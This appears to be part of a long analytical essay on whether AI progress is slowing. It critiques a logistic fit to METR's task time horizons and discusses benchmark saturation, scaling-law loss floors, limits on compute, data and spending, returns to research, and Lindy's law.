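| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39 min | 39 min | 39 min |
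| o3 | Apr 2025 | 92 min | 61 min | 84 min |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 110 min | 82 min | 119 min |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 137 min | 90 min | 131 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Nov 2025 | 162 min | 129 min | 166 min |

### Why the errors favoured the logistic curve

The logistic curve fits the latest systems much better than METR's curve does, but its estimate for GPT-2 is more than 10,000 times too low. That error hardly affects its score because it amounts to only two seconds. The last four systems in the table account for about 96% of the total squared error of METR's curve.

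METR fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors count the same at every level. By that standard, METR's line has a typical error of about 40%, while the logistic curve is off by a factor of about 30. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithms has no finite ceiling. The four latest horizons all lie above METR's line, so growth appears to speed up on the logarithmic scale.

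Ge and colleagues wanted to describe recent growth, which may be a good reason to care more about errors in minutes than percentage errors. But then the exponential should also be fitted to minutes, which cuts its error from 340 to about 88 and removes four fifths of the logistic curve's advantage.

The logistic curve's remaining advantage comes almost entirely from one system, GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Without it, the error is about 25 for the best logistic and 27 for the best exponential, a small gap given that the logistic has an extra parameter. Logistic curves with ceilings from about 250 minutes upwards then fit about equally well. The exponential fitted to the first 14 systems would have put Codex Max at about 230 minutes, but METR measured 162. That one reading below the trend was enough to produce a ceiling of 3.5 hours, much as a single low reading cut the ceiling in the example of eight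 yearly readings.

METR's horizons are too imprecise to support that conclusion, since Kwa and colleagues report wide error bars on each one. Ge and colleagues also concede that their comparison "is not fair", because they and METR minimized different kinds of error and tested the curves on the data used to fit them.

### One curve for base models and one for reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a slowdown. They divide an AI system's ability into two parts. The first comes from its base model, which learns from large amounts of text. The second comes from further training to reason through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They combine the two in the equation

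h = γ₁ b (1 + γ₂ r),

where b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for systems without reasoning training. Both follow logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1 over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The components are multiplied because reasoning needs a strong base model. Multiplying them also explains how growth could look exponential for years before it stops. Suppose two components each improve by 50% a year while far below their ceilings. Their product then grows by 125% a year. Once the first component levels off, growth falls to 50% a year, and once the second does too, growth ends. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of components with evenly spaced inflection points. After the last inflection point, the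 product can rise at most fourfold.

The plateau follows from assuming that no further component will arrive. As b and r approach 1, the horizon approaches a ceiling of γ₁(1 + γ₂). A third component would multiply this ceiling by 1 + γ₃, but earlier data would contain no information about γ₃. Mobile phone figures from before GSM had the same limitation.

Ge and colleagues largely acknowledge this. They write that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, and that METR's forecast in effect assumes that more will come. This describes the disagreement well, but their fit doesn't help to settle it. Kwa and colleagues had already considered a similar possibility, that the faster growth since 2024 was a one-time gain from training systems to carry out long sequences of actions, although they thought such training would more likely continue to speed up the trend.

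The evidence for the two-part model is also weak. Its error was 203.69, compared with 2,874.67 for a version in which both parts grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that logistic growth is more plausible. But METR's simple exponential, which is a special case of the second version with γ₂ close to zero, had an error of 339.93, so the exponential version could have done at least that well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted both versions to successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on horizons, so the errors are little help in deciding which kind of growth is right.

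The date for the reasoning inflection point is especially uncertain. It falls more than six months after the last system in the data, and reasoning systems had existed for only 14 months by then.

### What METR measured next

In January 2026, shortly before the preprint appeared, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Ge and colleagues had used the old set. The change lengthened GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, so we can't compare later results directly with the 210-minute ceiling. That ceiling was about 1.5 times GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks, so a rough equivalent on the new tasks is about 5.5 hours.

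| System | Released or tested | Horizon on the new tasks | Share of the adjusted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours | about 220% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Mar 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 290% |

The first two horizons come from METR's January announcement and the last two from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about a quarter. A lower figure for GPT-5 would also lower the adjusted ceiling, so the fit still fails after the correction.

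Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and METR had published Opus 4.5's time horizon before the preprint appeared. The fitted curve put growth at only about 80% of the ceiling at that point.

The adjustment relies on a single system, and the new tasks affected other systems differently. But Claude Opus 4.6 would fall below the original ceiling of 3.5 hours only if the new tasks had more than tripled horizon estimates. METR found no sign of such a large change in the overall trend. When it combined the new estimates with the old ones for the earliest systems, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as with the old estimates alone.

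METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take people only about 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best systems can already do most of it. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound. The warning doesn't weaken the case against the fitted ceiling, because that ceiling is far below 16 hours.

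The inflection date was wrong too. The fitted curve grows fastest in June 2025, at about 13 minutes of horizon per month, or 20 on the new tasks. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the leading horizon grew by more than 80 minutes per month.

METR's original exponential also predicted too low a time horizon. It was fitted to the same 15 systems and gives 169 minutes for early February 2026, less than the logistic curve's 184 minutes. The two curves don't cross until March. Claude Opus 4.6 was far above both predictions, so its result doesn't confirm that horizons double every seven months.

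The trend over a shorter period came closer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Extrapolating from GPT-5 at this rate gives a horizon of about 9 hours for February 2026. Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that growth might have sped up, but they had recent data on only a few systems.

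### Did the preprint make a forecast?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranks the preprint first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar projections and the United Nations' forecasts of birth rates. He points to a chart on which the next AI system after the analysis falls well off the fitted curve. He argues that every exponential must eventually bend, but not necessarily when someone analyses it.

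This result is consistent with the low-ceiling bias. As in the wind and solar fits, the inflection point came near the end of the data, about five months before the last system. Alexander's own default, Lindy's law, doesn't depend on locating an inflection point.

He treats the curve as a prediction, but Ge and colleagues say their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible, so a missed forecast does less damage to their argument.

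But they also make stronger claims. Their conclusion describes growth as plateauing or possibly linear, and the abstract says the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term. *Position*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is subtitled "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" and repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed. It also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts. A rolling test would be a good start, and would have shown how much the fitted ceiling depended on the latest system.

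The case shows that forecasts from these data are fragile, although the logistic forecast was more fragile than METR's. The logistic curve's ceiling disappears if we fit the curve to the logarithms of the data, and becomes almost arbitrary if we remove one system. METR's doubling time changed less, but enough to make its forecast for early 2026 several times too low.

### Is growth still exponential?

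METR's later measurements rule out the ceiling of 3.5 hours and the inflection point in June 2025. They don't rule out the two-part model, which puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, after the last of these measurements. Until then, both the model and an exponential predict growth.

Measurements from the second half of 2026 could help tell them apart, but METR's tasks are no longer hard enough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. If METR reported several later systems as "at least 16 hours", a careless reader might mistake the limit of the tests for a plateau in AI progress.

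Longer tasks would not fully solve the problem, because equal proportional increases in METR's time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Among tasks longer than those METR now uses, difficulty could again rise slowly with length, or it could rise unusually fast. Horizon growth could then speed up or slow down with no change in the underlying rate of progress.

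So far, this doesn't seem to have distorted the overall trend much. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human working time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis. They do not dispute the exponential growth that METR observed.

A time horizon may not have a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system able to complete at least half of the tasks that human experts can do, however long those tasks take, would have an infinite horizon. The horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before reaching that point. If AI systems never become that capable, the horizon may level off, but METR's data don't indicate where. At 16 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is less than 2% below the exponential it initially follows, and METR's measurements are far too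 imprecise to detect a difference that small.

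## What would show that AI scaling or a research regime is near its limit?

Besides curves fitted to dates, people who claim that AI progress is near a limit point to test scores that have stopped rising, a formula for the errors of language models, or shortages of data, power or money. These are limits on different things, and reaching one need not mean that AI itself is about to stop improving.

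### When a test runs out of problems

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of very hard mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch declared the set saturated. The top score can now rise by only about two points, so a graph of these scores will be almost flat however much AI systems improve at mathematics. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% may fit the scores well, but it gives no information about performance on harder problems.

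Scores can also level off below 100% because of errors in the benchmark. Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of its problems, so the two scores above come from slightly different sets. If a tenth of an answer key is wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score about 90%, and a plateau at that level would reflect the errors in the key.

A flat score is better evidence of a limit on AI if the test still contains many valid problems that people can solve, and if systems trained with much more computing power do no better on them.

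### Counting progress in points or in hours

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it doesn't run out when one of them does. It gives each AI system an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the scores come close to

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where α is how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. Like METR's formula for the time horizon, this is a logistic curve but not a growth curve.

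The highest index score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that system at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. METR's time horizon has instead grown exponentially since 2023, doubling about every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. The two trends are compatible, since at these rates the time horizon doubles about once for every 5 points the index gains.

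If that relation held exactly, a slowdown on one scale could be a speed-up on the other. In this made-up example, each row is one period later than the row above.

| Index | Gain in points | Time horizon | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | | 2.0 hours | |
| 155 | 5 | 4.0 hours | 2.0 |
| 159 | 4 | 7.0 hours | 3.0 |
| 162 | 3 | 10.6 hours | 3.6 |

Neither scale shows which description is right. The spacing of the index comes from the assumed logistic curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% on a test is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the systems differently. Hours are a real unit, but it would be odd to measure ability in them, because AI would then have progressed more in three months than in its whole previous history. By METR's later figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4.9 hours,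 and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, had one of about 12 hours.

Someone who says progress is slowing has to say in what unit, and why that unit matters. Growth in Epoch's index had not slowed by September 2026. That is evidence against a recent slowdown in test performance improvements, but it doesn't show how high the index can rise.

### The floor in a scaling law

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that this probability was typically about 14%. Researchers have found that the loss falls smoothly as models and data sets grow, and the usual formula for it is

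loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is now the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, the floor.

Like the ceiling of a logistic curve, the loss floor is hard to estimate because nobody has observed it. Suppose three training runs, with compute multiplied by the same factor each time, end with losses of 2.6, 2.2 and 2.0. If the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant factor from run to run, the floor is 1.8. If the middle reading is 1% too high, the estimate becomes 1.68, and if it is 1% too low, 1.87. This estimate is much steadier than the ceiling in the logistic example with three readings, because the last run is already close to the floor. But the estimated room for improvement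 is 0.32 or 0.13 instead of the true 0.2.

The best-known estimate comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models in 2022, including Chinchilla, and put E at 1.6934. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They fitted the same formula to these points and got 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimates differ by about four standard errors, mainly because the original team's software stopped searching too early, as that team later confirmed, rather than because of noise in the data. The software also produced a confidence interval so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate, justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

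The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, and to a model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss of the larger model | 1.75 | 1.85 |

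The two fits' predictions of Chinchilla's loss differ by less than 3%, but the 2022 fit leaves almost 50% more room for improvement than the refit. According to the 2022 fit, a model trained with about 55 times Chinchilla's compute would have a loss below the refit's floor.

The standard error of 0.03 also assumes that the formula is right. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted two formulas to the same results from 117 models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193. A more flexible formula called Farseer, in which the effect of more data depends on the size of the model, gave a floor of 0.0000008. Their average errors were 1.03% and 0.82%, so the fit to the 117 runs gives little basis for deciding whether the floor is substantial or close to zero.

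Luo and colleagues tested Farseer and the Chinchilla formula on three more models, which were larger and trained with more compute. The Chinchilla formula predicted too high a loss for all three, by 1.7 to 3.5%, as it would if its floor were too high. Farseer's largest error was about 1%.

It doesn't follow that the true floor is zero. Luo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it could be, because a passage of 4,000 tokens almost never occurs twice in any finite collection of text, so the token that follows it is completely determined within that collection. That explains how a model could in principle memorize its training data. But new text contains passages that could have continued in several ways, and seeing one continuation doesn't remove that uncertainty.

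Even with a single formula, the data may allow very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for all the fits that are about as good as the best one. On artificial data, they extended two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum to 300 times the range of the data, and the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four real sets of training runs, estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. Better software would narrow the spread, but the artificial example shows that this may not be enough.

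The floor isn't completely arbitrary, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the fitted constants barely change across three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that results can vary greatly with other choices, such as which training runs to include.

Some researchers now treat the floor as an assumption to vary. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses both an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte and a floor of 0.638, the lowest loss any model had achieved in the same setting. The true floor can't be higher than the second value, just as a ceiling can't be lower than the highest level already reached. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for image-processing models, gives both the same floor and states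 that this is a structural assumption, not something its data could identify.

Linguists cannot supply the floor for ordinary text either. It depends on how unpredictable language is when the reader knows everything that came before. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of this unpredictability converge extremely slowly as the amount of text grows.

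### Why a floor on errors is not a ceiling on ability

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor, given the information it has. If a text reports a fair coin toss, even a perfect predictor can give the right outcome only a 50% chance. Much of the uncertainty in ordinary text is like this, such as which name a novelist will choose for a character. A model at the floor still could not guess the name, but it would have learned to use everything in the earlier text that helps predict what comes next. In a mathematics paper, that would include judging whether the next step of a proof is valid.

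The loss is also an average over all tokens, and the ones that matter most for a task may be rare. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is correct, and a better model raises its probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(9)/1,000, or about 0.002. For a model like Chinchilla, that is about 0.1% of the total loss, too little to notice on most graphs, even though the model now usually gets the deciding token right.

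After training a model to predict text, developers can also train it to solve problems, give it more time to reason, or let it look things up. These changes don't have to lower the model's loss on ordinary text.

For some tasks the error floor does limit performance. If a company wants a system to predict which of two equally good designs a particular manager will prefer, some of the answer may depend on taste that no document records. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that more background information can remove some of the uncertainty in a task, but not the uncertainty that comes from subjective taste. If the company needs a lower error than that uncertainty allows, no amount of scaling will be enough, and the company will have to redefine the task.

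### Limits on data, power and money

Forecasters can avoid inferring a ceiling from past growth by arguing from causes, which means identifying something AI developers need and estimating when it will run short.

Data is the clearest case, because researchers can test whether it is the limiting factor. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) separate the number of different training examples from the total number a model sees, counting repeats. In their formula, making a model larger without adding new examples helps only up to a certain size, after which performance gets worse because the model starts to memorize the examples. When they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. A language model developer could run the same test by training larger and larger models on the same text, and would know the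 text had become the limit if the larger models stopped doing better.

Luo and colleagues found that code models kept improving with size throughout the range they tested. They think code models are usually small because good code is scarce and users want fast answers. Reusing examples can postpone a data shortage. Under Bryant and Liu's formula, it is best to train for longer on less data as data becomes more expensive.

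Power and money limit how fast developers can add compute. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts the largest operating data centre at about 946 megawatts. A centre 100 times as large would need about 95 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of average US electricity demand. Better chips would reduce that figure, but the power supply cannot grow a hundredfold many times over.

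The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Slower growth in spending could be one cause. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion. At that growth rate, they would spend about $4 trillion in 2029 and $7 trillion, or more than a fifth of current annual US GDP, in 2030. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then.

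A shortage of money would slow progress without creating a ceiling, and a scaling law gives a rough idea of the delay. With the 2024 constants for Chinchilla, ten times as much compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If compute grew only as fast as spending, a tenfold increase would take about 4 years at 77% a year and almost 13 years at 20% a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would shorten both periods.

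The case against an early slowdown is that AI companies' income has been growing too. *But won't we run out of data*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that these companies no longer depend on public funding, which governments cut in earlier "AI winters". It lists OpenAI's revenue as $3.7 billion in 2024 and a projected $12.7 billion in 2025. Sherwood News (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, more than three times its level a year earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters who study the inputs in detail think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years.

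These two cases are more compatible than they seem. Revenue that triples every year can support spending that grows by 77%, but revenue is only $20 billion against spending of $410 billion, so it would have to keep tripling for several years to pay for the data centres. Investors may not wait that long. A slowdown in spending is therefore likely around the end of the decade, but it could come sooner. The signs to watch are whether revenue keeps tripling and whether investors keep funding the spending, neither of which can be identified from a fitted curve.

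### When one approach is exhausted

Even good evidence that one research regime is near its limit is a poor guide to the next. Bryant and Liu point out that the constants in a scaling law apply only to one type of model, one kind of training data and one training method. A developer who changes any of these needs a new fit, which may have a different floor.

Luo and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of code and ordinary text. The ordinary text helped at small compute budgets, stopped helping as the budget grew, and eventually made the models worse at code. Anyone who tracked only the benefit of adding text would have missed that the models trained on pure code were still improving.

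Something similar may apply on a larger scale to the shift from scaling up pretraining to training models to reason. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when the old supply runs short, and that nobody knows how long this will last. As with stacked S-curves, we can't predict that from the record of the first approach.

To show that a regime is near its limit, researchers would need to greatly increase its main input, adjust everything else to suit, and find hardly any gain on tests that still have room for improvement. The case would be stronger if several laboratories got the same result and could explain why. To show that AI as a whole is near a limit, they would also need a reason, independent of past growth data, why no other approach will work.

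### Returns to research

A regime may also fade gradually, as each improvement takes more work than the last. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, measures this with a number usually called r, which is how many times software (the efficiency of AI algorithms) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling software requires doubling cumulative effort. If r is 0.5, it requires quadrupling cumulative effort.

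The value of r matters most if AI systems take over the research themselves, because better software then means more research. Suppose that the amount of research done each month is proportional to the level of software, and that the supply of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software then takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress speeds up. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 0.5, each takes twice as long. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

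Researchers can't estimate r from a fitted plateau without also measuring research effort, because r relates progress to effort and a growth curve relates progress to time. Suppose that software used to double every year and now doubles every two years. If total research effort has also gone from doubling every year to doubling every two years, r is still 1, and the slowdown came entirely from slower growth in hiring or funding. If effort is still doubling every year, r has fallen from 1 to 0.5. A logistic curve would fit both records equally well and give them the same ceiling, but after automation, software would grow exponentially in the first case and keep slowing down in the second.

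Models of this kind also need an estimate of how far software is from its ultimate limits. There must be some limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later paper from Forethought, assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) after AI systems become able to fully automate AI research. The paper gives a 60% chance that progress would at first speed up, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would happen within one year.

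The range for the distance came largely from asking people to guess how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. The paper calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says its specific numbers deserve little confidence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) similarly warns that it is a rough note. Critics can fairly object that nobody has much evidence for the distance, and that a precise-looking forecast may hide this.

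But curve fitting offers no better way to find the ceiling. If software has at least 20 doublings left, it is at less than a millionth of its ceiling, and a logistic curve would be less than 0.0001% below an exponential. No record of AI progress is precise enough to show that difference. In that case, a nearby plateau in a fitted curve would reflect the end of one regime, a drop in effort or an error in the data.

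### Do unexplained trends last about as long again?

Alexander prefers a causal model when one is available. He asks anyone who forecasts a limit to say what they assume about the growth of data centres and algorithms, and where they differ from existing models. For people who treat AI as a mystery, he applies Lindy's law. He dates the start of the current era of scaling to 2019, seven years ago, and so gives a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

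The figure follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted a years ends within another b years if that fraction is more than a/(a + b), which has a probability of

b / (a + b).

With a = 7 and b = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance of lasting at least seven more years is 50%.

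The answer depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from 1956, when researchers gave the field its name, the chance that the trend ends within two years is about 3%. If we count from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, the chance is 50%. Both are reasonable starting dates for "the trend", and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to write about a trend's limits when something draws their attention to it, such as a disappointing model or a sudden boom.

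In 2000, the physicist Carlton Caves raised a more basic objection to a general rule of this kind proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Caves argued that the rule makes sense only for processes with no known time scale. For example, it gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180, which we can reject because we know how long people live.

Forecasters know some of the time scales in AI too. Spending can't grow by 77% a year for seven more years, so the chance that it will is close to zero, not the 50% the rule gives. The rule also gives a 12.5% chance that scaling will stop within a year, which may be too high when companies have already ordered the chips and started on the buildings. The 22% is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows none of this, but it is a poor reason to ignore the evidence on inputs, and Alexander doesn't use it that way.

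His rule guards against assuming that a trend is about to bend, but it is just as easy to assume wrongly that the trend will continue. A ceiling that nobody has detected may still be close, especially if it depends on an input that runs out suddenly. Suppose that a laboratory triples its training data every year and has used 4% of the suitable text. After two years it has used 36%, and every model so far has landed on the trend. A curve fitted at that point would show no sign of a ceiling, although the laboratory would run out of new text in less than a year.
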